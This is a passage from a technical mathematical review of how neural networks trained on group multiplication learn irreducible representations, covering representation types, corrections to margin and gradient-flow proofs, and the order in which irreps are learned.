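| x₃ | −x₂ | x₁ | x₀ |

The sixteen entries contain only four different functions on the group, up to sign. For example, x₀ equals 1 at the element 1, −1 at the element −1 and 0 elsewhere. The four functions span the odd functions on Q8, those with f(−g) = −f(g).

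Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning Words in Groups*, give the dimension of this span for each type. With d for the dimension of the complex irrep, n for that of the real irrep and D for that of the span, the types compare as follows:

| | Real type | Complex type | Quaternionic type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Commuting maps | real numbers | complex numbers | quaternions |
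| n | d | 2d | 2d |
| D | d² | 2d² | d² |
| n²/D | 1 | 2 | 4 |

(In one table, Shutman and colleagues list the two-dimensional irrep of S3 under complex type. The indicator shows that it is real.)

### Where the margin proof breaks

Morwani and colleagues work with real irreps throughout and rely on three facts about them: there are as many irreps as conjugacy classes, the squares of their dimensions add up to |G|, and their matrix entries form an orthogonal basis for the functions on the group. If some irreps are not real, at least two of these facts fail:

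| Group | Conjugacy classes | Real irreps | Elements | Sum of n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| Z₃ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Q8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4·1 + 16 = 20 |

Q8 still has as many real irreps as conjugacy classes, because only complex-type irreps merge in pairs and Q8 has none. The correct count for every group is |G| = ΣD, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 for Z₃ and 4·1 + 4 = 8 for Q8.

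The most serious problem is that the matrix entries no longer form an orthogonal basis. The proof expands each weight vector in the entries R(g)ᵢⱼ, with coefficients in a matrix α, and uses their orthogonality to drop the cross terms. For Z₃, the top-left and bottom-right entries are the same cosine, so their product averages 1/2 instead of 0 and the cross terms remain.

The matrix α isn't unique either. The cosine on Z₃ can be written with a single nonzero coefficient, which makes α rank one, or with half the weight on each of the two equal entries, which makes it rank two. The rank of α is therefore not well defined.

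The step that adds up R(g) over a conjugacy class also fails for Z₃. Each class there has one element, and the matrix of the element 1 is a rotation by 120°, which is not a multiple of the identity. This step still works for Q8 because every class sum is a multiple of the identity. For example, the matrices of i and −i add up to zero.

### Repairing the margin argument

In modular addition, margin maximisation selects single features even though the irreps are not all real. For an odd prime p, every non-trivial irrep of Zₚ has complex type, so the general theorem does not apply. Morwani and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case using the ordinary complex Fourier transform. It predicts that each neuron uses one conjugate pair of irreps, which combine into a cosine, rather than one irrep.

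The same approach works for every finite group. One does the Fourier calculation with complex irreps and uses the fact that the weights are real only at the end. Let q* be uniform over input pairs, and let τ(g) be the weight of the wrong answer abg, with equal weights for conjugate elements and for inverses. A neuron's average weighted gap is then

2 Σ_ρ d_ρ K_ρ tr( ŵ(ρ)* v̂(ρ) û(ρ) ), with K_ρ = 1 − (1/d_ρ) Σ_g τ(g) χ_ρ(g)

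where ρ runs over the non-trivial complex irreps. The number K_ρ is real and is the same for ρ and ρ̄, so one can group the terms by real irrep. If a real irrep of dimension n holds a share ε of the neuron's squared length, it can contribute at most a constant times

(K/√n) ε^(3/2)

This is the expression from the original proof with n in place of d. The power 3/2 again forces an optimal neuron to lie entirely in one real irrep.

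The minimax theorem guarantees that suitable weights τ exist for a wide enough network, as it does when the class condition fails. Averaging over relabellings makes these weights equal on conjugate elements. The task also has the symmetry (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹, so the weights can be averaged over inverses in the same way. So for every finite group, each neuron in a wide enough network with the largest L₂,₃ margin lies in one irrep or one conjugate pair.

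If the weights that make all non-trivial real irreps tie are positive, the largest margin is

2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ D√n)

with the sum over the non-trivial real irreps. For real type, D√n = d^2.5, which gives the formula of Morwani and colleagues. For an odd prime p there are (p − 1)/2 real irreps with n = D = 2, and the formula reproduces the margin in their separate theorem for modular addition.

The formula also covers groups outside both theorems. On Q₈, the weights are 5/11 for the negative of the right answer and 1/11 for each of the other six wrong answers. The sum ΣD√n is 3 + 4·2 = 11, so the largest margin is about 0.0124. On Z₆, the weights are also positive, and the sum is 1 + 4√2 ≈ 6.66, the same as for S₃. The two groups of order six therefore have the same largest margin, 0.0236, although their features differ.

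### Conjugate pairs under gradient flow

He and colleagues use complex irreps from the start, so they avoid the problem with real bases. For a real weight vector u, û(ρ̄) is the complex conjugate of û(ρ), so a neuron can't contain one member of a conjugate pair without the other. They track only one coefficient from each pair in their proof.

For complex type, real weights place no further restriction on û(ρ), which can be any complex d × d matrix. Such a matrix has 2d² real parameters, which equals the dimension D of the span. A rank-one coefficient is therefore possible, so the theorem's conclusion can hold. The experiment on C₇ ⋊ C₃, a group of odd order, tests this case.

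If ρ is equivalent to ρ̄, real weights restrict û(ρ) itself. When ρ is of real type, a suitable basis makes every ρ(g) real, so û(ρ) is a real matrix, which can still have rank one. The restriction is stronger when ρ is of quaternionic type.

### Why rank one is impossible for quaternionic type

The following calculation uses only the definition of the Fourier coefficient. Let ρ be a unitary irrep that is equivalent to its conjugate. There is then a unitary matrix J with Jρ̄(g) = ρ(g)J for every g. Define a map T by

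T(x) = J x̄

T is antilinear, which means T(λx) = λ̄T(x) for any complex number λ. It commutes with the representation because T(ρ(g)x) = Jρ̄(g)x̄ = ρ(g)T(x).

T² is linear and commutes with every ρ(g), so by Schur's lemma it is a constant times the identity. The constant is real because T commutes with T², and it has absolute value 1 because J is unitary. If T² = 1, the vectors with T(x) = x form a real d-dimensional space that every ρ(g) preserves, so ρ has real type. Therefore, if ρ has quaternionic type, T² = −1.

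If the weight vector u is real, its coefficient û(ρ) is a sum of the matrices ρ(g⁻¹) multiplied by real numbers. T commutes with these matrices and with real numbers, so it commutes with û(ρ) and maps the image of û(ρ) to itself.

Any complex subspace that T maps to itself has even dimension. If x is a nonzero vector in the subspace, T(x) cannot be a multiple of x, because T(x) = λx would give T²(x) = |λ|²x, which cannot equal −x. So x and T(x) span a plane, and T preserves both this plane and the part of the subspace perpendicular to it. Repeating the argument on the perpendicular part splits the whole subspace into planes.

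The rank of û(ρ) is the dimension of its set of outputs, so it must be even, and a nonzero coefficient can't have rank one however the network is trained. By the same argument, the singular vectors for each singular value span a space of even dimension, so every singular value occurs an even number of times.

On Q8 one can check this directly. Shutman and colleagues write the two-dimensional irrep, with ι for the imaginary unit, as

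- i ↦ the diagonal matrix with entries ι and −ι;
- j ↦ the matrix with top row 0, 1 and bottom row −1, 0;
- k ↦ the matrix with top row 0, ι and bottom row ι, 0.

Let x₀ = (u(1) − u(−1))/8, x₁ = (u(i) − u(−i))/8, and define x₂ and x₃ in the same way from j and k. The coefficient û(ρ) is then

| | |
|---|---|
| x₀ − ιx₁ | −x₂ − ιx₃ |
| x₂ − ιx₃ | x₀ + ιx₁ |

Its determinant is x₀² + x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and multiplying the matrix by its conjugate transpose gives this number times the identity. Both singular values therefore equal √(x₀² + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²). The ratio of singular values that He and colleagues use to measure rank would be exactly 1 for such a neuron throughout training.

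### What happens to the gradient-flow theorem

The error in the proof by He and colleagues comes from allowing û(ρ) to be any complex d × d matrix, even when ρ is equivalent to its conjugate. For Q8, this gives each weight vector 16 real dimensions instead of 8. The larger space contains rank-one coefficients that no real weight vector can produce.

The proof shows that a state of rank two is a saddle by moving a little length from one singular value to the other. Real weights cannot escape this way on Q8, because the two singular values must stay equal.

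For Q8, the possible end states of a neuron and their energies are:

| End state | Energy | Possible with real weights? |
|---|---|---|
| a one-dimensional irrep | 0.044 | yes |
| the two-dimensional irrep, rank one | 0.031 | no |
| the two-dimensional irrep, rank two | 0.022 | yes |

The rank-two state is a local maximum of the energy for real weights. Suppose a neuron in this state moves a small length δ from each of its three vectors into other irreps. The energy is a product of three coefficients, so the other irreps add at most order δ³ to it, while the two-dimensional irrep's contribution drops by order δ². The total energy therefore falls, and neurons that start close enough to such states flow back to them. These starting points fill a positive volume, so with random initialization the rank-one statement fails with positive probability on Q8.

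The theorem needs a small correction. In a higher-dimensional quaternionic irrep, the proof's escape moves still work if they change two equal singular values together. These moves rule out ranks of four and above, so the corrected theorem is that a neuron in a quaternionic irrep ends with rank two and equal singular values.

The geometric description of the features needs even less change. For all three types, the final weights have the form

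u(a) = ⟨r, R(a)q⟩

up to scale, where R is the real irrep and the vectors q and r are real. The picture of a moving arrow q and a fixed direction r therefore still applies. For quaternionic type the arrow lives in a real space of dimension 2d, and this single product has rank two when one expresses it through the complex matrices of ρ.

Most of the other conclusions of He and colleagues are unaffected:

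- Each neuron still ends in one irrep or one conjugate pair.
- The three alignment relations, such as ŵ being a positive multiple of v̂û, still hold for the rank-two coefficients.
- The abelian results involve only one-dimensional irreps, which can't have quaternionic type because their rank would have to be even.
- Groups of odd order, symmetric groups and dihedral groups have no quaternionic irreps.

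The second stage of training can still succeed on Q8. If the vectors p, q and r of the neurons in the two-dimensional irrep point in all directions equally often, the average of u(a)v(b)w(c) is a positive multiple of χ(abc⁻¹), as it is for irreps of real type. This character distinguishes the right answer from its negative, which the one-dimensional irreps cannot do.

### Experiments beyond real type

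Shutman and colleagues provide direct evidence for groups with irreps of complex and quaternionic type. Most of their experiments use what they call the Hadamard model. Its neurons compute u_a v_b w, so the unwanted squares from (u_a + v_b)² never appear. They trained it by gradient descent on the full multiplication table, with squared-error loss and no constraint on the lengths of the weight vectors.

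One of their groups, M₅(2), has 32 elements. Two elements x and y generate it, with x¹⁶ = y² = e and yxy = x⁹. It has four two-dimensional irreps of complex type, which form two conjugate pairs. In the trained networks, each neuron settled in a single real irrep, so the neurons could be counted irrep by irrep. The table gives medians over 20 runs:

| Neurons in the network | Accuracy | Total loss | Neurons in each two-dimensional pair |
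|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 and 19 |
| 80 | 100% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26 and 25 |

These numbers match a calculation of how many neurons a pair needs. In the Hadamard model, each neuron supplies one product of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices usually takes eight products, but Strassen's method takes only seven. For a conjugate pair, each of these is a product of complex numbers, which takes three real products with a similar trick. Each pair therefore needs at most 3 × 7 = 21 neurons. In the 80-neuron network, both pairs had more than 21 neurons, and the loss was nearly zero.

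For an irrep of quaternionic type and dimension 2, such as that of Q8, the corresponding bound is eight. A known shortcut for multiplying quaternions uses the same number of real products, instead of the usual sixteen. Shutman and colleagues also trained the Hadamard model on Q8. They conclude from their results across groups that the weights eventually separate into single real irreps, whatever the type.

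They prove that if every neuron starts in a single real irrep, gradient descent keeps it there, and that nearby states tend to move closer to such a separation. They do not prove that a random start leads to one, but He and colleagues prove this for their idealised flow.

The Q8 runs support the single-irrep claim only weakly, since the odd functions make up half of all functions on the group. They can't test the claim about rank, because every nonzero coefficient in the two-dimensional irrep has rank two before training starts. The same is true of the two-dimensional quaternionic irreps in the experiments on the dicyclic group of order 104.

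A proper test needs a quaternionic irrep of dimension at least four. The group S3 × Q8 has one, the tensor product of the two-dimensional irreps of S3 and Q8, and its indicator is 1 × (−1) = −1. With random weights, the coefficient would almost always have rank four, and the corrected theorem predicts that training reduces the rank to two.

### Abelian groups with self-conjugate irreps

The more detailed abelian results of He and colleagues require that no non-trivial irrep equal its own conjugate, so every non-trivial irrep must have indicator 0. The margin theorem for groups instead requires every indicator to be 1. Addition modulo an odd number satisfies He and colleagues' condition, and bitwise XOR, whose group is a sum of copies of Z₂, satisfies the margin theorem's, but Z₆ satisfies neither.

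On an abelian group, a self-conjugate irrep takes only the values 1 and −1. The coefficient of a real weight vector is then real, so its phase can only be 0° or 180°. Two parts of the argument used for groups of odd order therefore do not hold here.

The first change is in phase alignment. For a conjugate pair, a misaligned phase can rotate gradually to the right value. If a neuron starts with only a self-conjugate irrep and the wrong sign, its phase cannot rotate, so it stays misaligned. If the neuron also contains other irreps, the self-conjugate irrep's coefficient can shrink to zero and grow again with the opposite sign.

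The second is the cancellation of unwanted terms when both inputs share their weights. Z₂ shows the problem in its simplest form. Let s(0) = 1 and s(1) = −1, and suppose a neuron has learned u = v = ±s. Alignment makes w a positive multiple of s, whichever sign u has. Up to scale, the neuron's output is

(s(a) + s(b))² s(c)

If a and b differ, this is zero for both answers, so the network cannot select 1 as the answer to 0 + 1. Adding neurons does not help, because every aligned neuron has the same output up to a positive factor. The restriction in the abelian theorem is therefore necessary when the inputs share weights.

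Separate input weights remove this particular obstacle. The signs of u and v can then differ, and alignment gives w the product of the two signs. The four combinations together contribute

2(s(a) + s(b))² s(c) − 2(s(a) − s(b))² s(c) = 8 s(a)s(b)s(c)

which is positive for the right answer and negative for the wrong one.

He et al. trained a wide network on Z₂ ⊕ Z₃ ⊕ Z₅, a group with 30 elements, one non-trivial self-conjugate irrep and 14 conjugate pairs. A neuron in the self-conjugate irrep can reach √2 times the energy of a neuron in a conjugate pair, but fewer neurons learned the self-conjugate irrep than learned a typical pair. The initial weights may explain this, because the self-conjugate irrep has only one of the 30 real dimensions, while each pair has two. He et al. leave open how irreps and phases are finally distributed for such groups.

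### What complex weights would change

With complex weights, û(ρ) and û(ρ̄) would no longer determine each other, so a neuron could use only one member of a conjugate pair. Suppose a neuron's score for c is the real part of u(a)v(b)w̄(c), where w̄ is the conjugate of w. On Zₙ, a single neuron with u, v and w all equal to e^(2πikm/n) would then compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n) exactly. The real Hadamard model needs three neurons for this.

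Complex weights would also remove the even-rank restriction, because a complex number does not commute with the antilinear map T. Every irrep of Q8 is equivalent to its conjugate, so the 16-dimensional space in the proof of He and colleagues is the space of complex weight vectors on Q8. In a complex network with this score, rank-one coefficients in the two-dimensional irrep would be stable, with energy 0.031, and the rank-two state would be a saddle. Strassen's method would then apply directly, with seven complex products instead of eight real ones.

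Complex weights would let the phases rotate into alignment, but the tie on Z₂ would remain. If u = v = e^(iφ)s, alignment gives w the phase 2φ, which cancels the phase of the squared sum, and the score is again (s(a) + s(b))²s(c). The network would still need separate weights for its two inputs.

Shutman and colleagues report that a complex-valued version of their problem behaves much like the real one. They suggest using the complex version to compute a group's irreps numerically by training a wide network on the multiplication table, sorting the neurons into orthogonal blocks, and finding the space that each block spans. With real weights, the same procedure would recover only the real irreps, merging each conjugate pair into one block.

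## Which irreducible representations does a network learn?

The margin and gradient-flow arguments both predict that each neuron will use a single irrep or conjugate pair, but they give different predictions about which irreps a particular network will use. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality. The weak form holds if all networks trained on a task take their features from one family, such as the irreps of the group. The strong form also requires them to take the same members of that family. Their experiments support the weak form but are evidence against the strong one.

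### Fifty networks trained on S5

Chughtai and colleagues trained their one-hidden-layer network on S5 from 50 random initializations. They counted an irrep as learned if the correlation between its character and the network's scores exceeded 0.005. In the table, the gap is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score when the irrep's character alone determines the scores.

| Irrep | Dimension | Gap | Runs that learned it |
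|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 0 | most common |
| standard | 4 | 2 | most common |
| standard × sign | 4 | 3 | fewer |
| two further irreps | 5 | 4 | fewer |
| largest irrep | 6 | 5 | none |

In most runs, the network learned two irreps, typically the sign and standard ones, but in some it learned more. The researchers had expected networks to learn no irreps above dimension 4, the smallest dimension of a faithful irrep of S5, and to learn an arbitrary one of the two irreps of that size. But networks commonly learned five-dimensional irreps, and they learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign, although the product performs better for weights of the same total size.

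The sign irrep may be part of the reason, since networks consistently learned it early. In the main S5 network, it appeared around epoch 250, while the standard irrep appeared only around epoch 50,000. Adding the sign character raises the standard irrep's gap to 3 but leaves the product's gap at 3, because the product's highest-scoring wrong answers include some that are off by a three-cycle, and three-cycles have sign +1. Once a network has learned the sign irrep, the two four-dimensional irreps are therefore equally good by this measure, but that doesn't explain why the standard irrep is more common.

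The number of irreps also depends on the architecture. Transformers consistently learned fewer than the one-hidden-layer networks, despite having more parameters.

### Why irreps are missing

Morwani and colleagues proved that an S5 network with the largest L₂,₃ margin uses every non-trivial irrep, with the largest share for the six-dimensional one. None of the 50 networks used that irrep.

One likely reason is width. The construction behind the theorem needs 432 neurons for the six-dimensional irrep alone. The main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues had 128, just enough for one four-dimensional irrep under that construction. These neuron counts aren't strict minimums for ReLU networks, since the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe needs only 25 neurons for the standard irrep.

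The penalty on the weights also differed, because each input weight in this design is an entry of a product of two matrices, the embedding and the first layer. Ordinary weight decay on the two factors acts like a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours products of low rank. The sign and standard irreps together give the embedding a rank of 1 + 16 = 17, while all the non-trivial irreps would give it a rank of 119. Weight decay therefore probably discourages additional irreps.

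Finally, cross-entropy gradients become very small once a network gets the answers right. The main S5 network's loss was close to zero with two irreps, so it had almost no gradient towards learning a third. Morwani and colleagues had kept raising the learning rate to counter this.

### How irreps compete inside a neuron

He and colleagues ask what determines the irrep that a single neuron ends up with. Their first observation concerns the energy Ω, which the idealised flow increases. If a neuron lies entirely in one irrep, its energy is at most

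|G|^(−3/2) / √n

where n is the dimension of the irrep in real form. (He and colleagues go on to describe the bound as falling like d^(−3/2), but that is the rate for the trace alone, before multiplication by d.) Small irreps can therefore reach higher energies. On S4, the sign irrep can reach √3 times the energy of a three-dimensional one.

In the experiment on S4, the proportion of neurons in a wide network that learned an irrep rose with the irrep's dimension. If every neuron had ended at the highest energy available, all of them would have learned one-dimensional irreps.

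He and colleagues attribute this to the random initialization. A random weight vector on S4 has on average 4% of its squared length in the sign irrep, 17% in the two-dimensional irrep and 38% in each three-dimensional one. The flow then amplifies the initial differences.

For abelian groups without non-trivial self-conjugate irreps, part (ii) of their Theorem 5.3 identifies the winner exactly. It applies to the approximate flow under three further assumptions:

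- both inputs share their weights;
- the input and output weights start with Fourier coefficients of equal size at every irrep;
- the phases start in alignment at every irrep.

The non-trivial irrep with the largest coefficient at the start then wins, together with its conjugate.

The reason is a simple feedback. Write α for the size of the coefficient at one irrep. Under these assumptions, α changes at a rate proportional to

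α(α − A)

where A is the average of all the sizes, weighted by each irrep's share of the squared length, with the trivial irrep counting as zero. An irrep grows if it is larger than this average and shrinks if it is smaller.

Suppose a neuron on Z₇ starts with no constant part and with sizes in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3 at its three frequencies. The shares are 50%, 32% and 18%, so A is 4.32 on the same scale. The first frequency grows and the other two shrink. As length moves to the first frequency, A rises towards that frequency's size, and the other two fall further behind.

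Let r be the initial ratio between the winner and its strongest non-trivial rival. The time until the winner is 1/ε times as large as that rival is of order

M/(κ|G|α₀) · log( (1/ε − 1)/(r − 1) )

where α₀ is the winner's initial size. (The trivial irrep fades on a separate timescale.) For ε = 0.01, the logarithm is 5.3 if r = 1.5 and 9.2 if r = 1.01, so even a lead of 1% less than doubles the time.

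He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random initial weights determine which feature the network learns. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that initial weights might reveal which features a network will learn, and the theorem confirms this in an idealised case. With random phases, the feature with the largest initial coefficient may not be the one learned, because a coefficient shrinks at first if its phase is badly misaligned.

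The same calculation works for matrices if the three coefficients start with equal singular values and matching directions. Each singular value s then changes at a rate proportional to s(s − A′), where A′ is the corresponding weighted average of the singular values, so the largest singular value comes to dominate, whichever irrep it belongs to. This helps explain the trend on S4, because an irrep of dimension d has d singular values, and the largest of them tends to be bigger when d is higher. For irreps of real type in a large group, the largest singular value averages about 0.80/|G| for dimension 1 and 1.25/|G| for dimension 2, and its average approaches 2/|G| for high dimensions. This is a partial explanation and not a proof, because a random start doesn't have matching directions.

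### Independent neurons would learn more irreps

In the idealised first stage, neurons do not affect each other, so the number of irreps a whole network should learn can be calculated. Z₁₁₃ has 56 equally likely conjugate pairs of irreps. If 128 neurons each learned one pair independently, the network would use about 50 pairs on average. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on Z₁₁₃ used 10 to 15.

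The discrepancy is even larger on S5, where none of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep. If each neuron had even a one-in-six chance of learning it, the probability that all 128 neurons would fail to do so would be below one in a billion.

The energy also depends on an irrep only through its dimension and type. The flow therefore gives the standard irrep of S5 and its product with the sign equal chances, which does not match the results. The mismatch could come from the ReLU, weight decay, the incomplete table or interactions between neurons, all of which the idealised flow leaves out.

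### Learning one irrep at a time

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of training in which neurons do affect each other. The network receives k group elements and must predict their product g₁g₂···gₖ, which generalises the group composition task (k = 2).

They also allow codes other than one-hot. The code for each element g is a fixed template x, a list of |G| numbers, with its entries permuted according to g. On Zₙ, this shifts the template by g places. A template with a single spike gives the one-hot code, while a smooth bump gives neighbouring numbers similar codes. The network must output the code of the product, and training minimises the squared error over all |G|ᵏ sequences.

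The template must have mean zero, which makes the target average to zero over any one input with the others held fixed. No sum of functions of single inputs can correlate with the target, so a linear network can't solve the task.

A neuron in the two-layer network has one weight vector for each position and an output vector w. It computes

σ( ⟨u₁, x₁⟩ + ... + ⟨uₖ, xₖ⟩ ) w

where xⱼ is the code of the j-th element and σ is a polynomial of degree k. With k = 2, a square and one-hot codes, this is the familiar neuron (u_a + v_b)² w. As in that case, the useful term is the one that involves every input, here the product of all k inner products.

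The analysis uses alternating gradient flow, a framework that Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues introduced in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025). It describes training in the limit of vanishingly small initial weights. In that limit a neuron is either dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, or active. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The active neurons stay still. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce. This correlation is the neuron's utility.
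2. The dormant neurons with the highest utility become active. They grow quickly and, together with the neurons that were already active, reduce the loss as far as they can.

The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a plateau during each first step and a drop during each second.

For k = 2 and one-hot codes, the utility at the start of training is proportional to the energy Ω. Unlike Ω, the utility depends on the residual, so once active neurons reproduce the target's component in an irrep, that irrep disappears from the utility. The remaining dormant neurons can then increase their utility only through the other irreps.

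### What sets the order

Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next irrep is the one, among those not yet learned, with the largest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / n^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest singular value of the template's Fourier coefficient, and n is again the dimension in real form. The theorem assumes that each x̂(ρ) is either zero or invertible and that no two irreps tie, except for conjugates. The proof that each neuron does best with a single irrep follows the margin argument, with the power (k + 1)/2 in place of 3/2.

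A structured template therefore fixes the learning order before training. If the template on Z₇ has coefficients of size 3, 2 and 1 at its three frequencies, the corresponding values for k = 2 are in the ratio 27 : 8 : 1, and the network learns the frequencies in that order from any sufficiently small initialization.

One-hot encodings remove this information. The Fourier coefficients of a one-hot vector have the same size in every irrep, so only dimension distinguishes the irreps. On Zₙ with n odd, all the conjugate pairs tie, so the theorem doesn't apply and the random initialization determines which of them the network learns.

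On S5 with one-hot codes, the formula gives these values:

| Dimension | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| k = 5 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.028 |

The sign irrep should come first, then the irreps of dimension 4, 5 and 6. The 50 networks broadly followed this order, learning the sign irrep early and never learning the six-dimensional one. Marchetti and colleagues present the order as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues had failed to find. They think it was hard to detect because the bias towards small irreps is slight for k = 2 and grows with k. But the formula ranks the standard irrep and its product with the sign equally, and such ties are common. For one-hot codes, it therefore supports a weaker claim than strong universality.

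This result is compatible with the finding that larger irreps have more neurons, because a small irrep may have few neurons that grow fast and a large one many that grow slowly. The main S5 network fits this description, with 7 neurons for the sign irrep, which it learned early, and 119 for the standard irrep, which it learned late.

The order also has little to do with how much each irrep reduces the loss. With one-hot codes on S5, the sign irrep makes up less than 1% of the target's squared length and the six-dimensional irrep makes up 30%. Under squared error, that 30% stays in the loss until the network learns the irrep. Cross-entropy only requires the right answer to score far enough above the others, which is another reason why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues could do without the six-dimensional irrep.

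### Tests of the predicted order

Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with squared activation on abelian and non-abelian groups and observed the predicted staircase for k = 2. To make the steps visible, they had chosen templates with well-separated sizes and much larger coefficients for low-dimensional irreps. These runs support the formula where the order is easiest to see, but are weaker evidence that it holds for templates in which a large irrep should be learned first.

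For S3, the formula predicts that the network learns the two-dimensional irrep before the sign irrep if its coefficient is more than 2^((k−1)/(2k+2)) times as large as the sign irrep's. This threshold is 1.12 for k = 2 and 1.26 for k = 5, and it approaches √2 for long sequences.

For one-hot codes on S3, with the mean removed, the sign irrep's value is 1.4 times that of the two-dimensional irrep for k = 2 and 4 times for k = 5. In experiments with k from 2 to 5, networks learned the sign irrep first, and the two-dimensional irrep followed after a delay that increased with k. The scale of the initial weights also increased with k, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 2 to 2 × 10⁻³ for k = 5, so the delays are not directly comparable.

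To describe each drop in the loss, Marchetti and colleagues also assume that enough neurons activate together and that these neurons stay in their irrep while they grow. They observe in practice that neurons stay in their irrep, but do not prove it.

### Width, recurrence and depth

A two-layer network pays a high price for long sequences, because it has to extract a product of k numbers from powers of sums. For three numbers and a cubic activation, this takes four neurons:

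24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

In general it takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons when the activation is a pure k-th power and 2ᵏ for the other polynomials. Marchetti and colleagues show that a network can solve the whole task with

(k + 1) 2ᵏ Σ d^(k+1)

neurons, where the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps and counts each conjugate pair once. The factor k + 1 cancels unwanted terms that arise from conjugate pairs, so groups whose irreps are all real do not need it. For such groups and a squared activation, the count falls to 2Σd³, the width in the margin theorem.

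The researchers tested the prediction for cyclic groups in 2,205 training runs, covering 21 group sizes, 21 widths and five sequence lengths. Networks could learn the task almost perfectly at the width predicted by the theoretical formula. Somewhat narrower networks often reached partial solutions, and their training was frequently unstable.

Networks with more steps or layers can avoid the exponential growth because group multiplication is associative. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, can multiply the first two elements, then multiply the result by the third, and so on. Its weights are those of a two-layer network for k = 2, plus a matrix that turns each output code back into a left input. That matrix mixes only hidden features that belong to the same irrep or to its conjugate. A deep network can instead multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel and then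 multiply pairs of the results, which takes log₂ k layers.

For addition modulo 101, the constructions need the following numbers of neurons:

| Sequence length k | Two-layer network | Recurrent network | Deep network, widest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 8 | 57,600 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 27,852,800 | 300 | 2,400 |

The recurrent network takes k − 1 steps, so for k = 16 it needs 15, while the deep network needs four layers.

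These constructions show that efficient solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Some evidence suggests that it does in the recurrent case. Marchetti and colleagues trained recurrent networks to add pairs of numbers componentwise modulo n, and the networks learned irreps one at a time. The recurrent weight matrix became approximately block-diagonal, with blocks that matched the irreps, as in the construction.

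### The distribution of learned irreps

In September 2026, Levine posed the remaining question as an open problem for mathematicians. The problem concerns a finite group and a one-hidden-layer network of fixed width, with Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. Levine asked for the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay.

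The problem appears to be open as of December 2026. For abelian groups of odd order, He and colleagues solve a simpler version in which each neuron is equally likely to learn any non-trivial irrep, but their setting has no weight decay and the neurons learn independently. They list the distribution for non-abelian groups as an open problem. The analysis by Marchetti and colleagues includes interactions between neurons, but it relies on squared error and vanishing initial weights, and it doesn't determine which irrep is learned when there is a tie.

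Levine says a solution would have to explain the results of Chughtai and colleagues. The hardest result to explain may be the difference between the standard irrep of S5 and its product with the sign. Both current theories treat these two irreps identically, so a solution will have to use some property other than dimension and type.

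## How far does the prediction hold beyond full multiplication tables?

The theorems about single-irrep neurons concern networks that multiply two group elements, train on every pair and receive one-hot inputs. Changing any of these conditions can change the features, though representation theory often still limits what they can be.

### Longer expressions in two elements

Shutman and colleagues trained networks to compute "words", fixed expressions such as aba or a²b, instead of the product ab. In a network that computes ab, all three weight vectors of a neuron tend to lie in the same irrep, but longer words are different.

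Take the word a²b on S3, and let M be the two-dimensional irrep. The part of the answer in this irrep is M(a²b) = M(a²)M(b). As functions of b, the entries of this product lie in M. As functions of a, they need not. The top-left entry of M(a²) equals 1 at the identity and at the swaps, which all square to the identity, and −1/2 at the two rotations. In terms of characters,

M₁₁(a²) = 1/2 − (1/2) sign(a) + (1/2) χ_M(a)

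so the weights for a need the trivial and sign irreps as well as M.

Every entry of M(a²) is a sum of products of two entries of M(a). Such products are the matrix entries of the tensor product M ⊗ M, a four-dimensional representation whose character is the square of χ_M. Its values on the identity, swaps and rotations are 4, 0 and 1, the sum of the three rows of the character table. M ⊗ M therefore splits into one copy of each irrep of S3. A group's fusion rules list which irreps each tensor product contains.

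Shutman and colleagues prove that fusion limits which irreps can matter for any word. If the output weights lie in a real irrep ζ, and a or its inverse appears n times in the word, then only the irreps in the n-fold tensor product of ζ with itself can matter for a. The same rule applies to b. If each letter appears once, the product is ζ, which gives the familiar single-irrep neuron. For a²b on S4, only 13 of the 125 ways to choose one real irrep each for a, b and c occur in the table of answers.

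### How many neurons a word needs

In the Hadamard model, each neuron computes a product u(a)v(b)w(c). The fewest neurons that can reproduce a table of answers exactly is the table's tensor rank, the smallest number of these products that add up to the table. The rank is at most |G|², because a lookup table can use one neuron for each pair (a, b).

Shutman and colleagues find better upper bounds on the rank by grouping the allowed combinations of irreps into blocks. A block that involves p dimensions of functions of a, q of functions of b and r of functions of c needs at most as many neurons as the product of the two smallest of p, q and r. The table gives the best totals for three groups. D8 is the symmetry group of a regular octagon, and the long word is aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹.

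| Group | Elements | Lookup table | a²b or aba | Long word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 24 | 576 | 342 | 458 |
| D8 | 16 | 256 | 52 | 40 |
| M₅(2) | 32 | 1,024 | 152 | 48 |

(Shutman and colleagues print 446 for the long word on S4, but the blocks they list add up to 458.)

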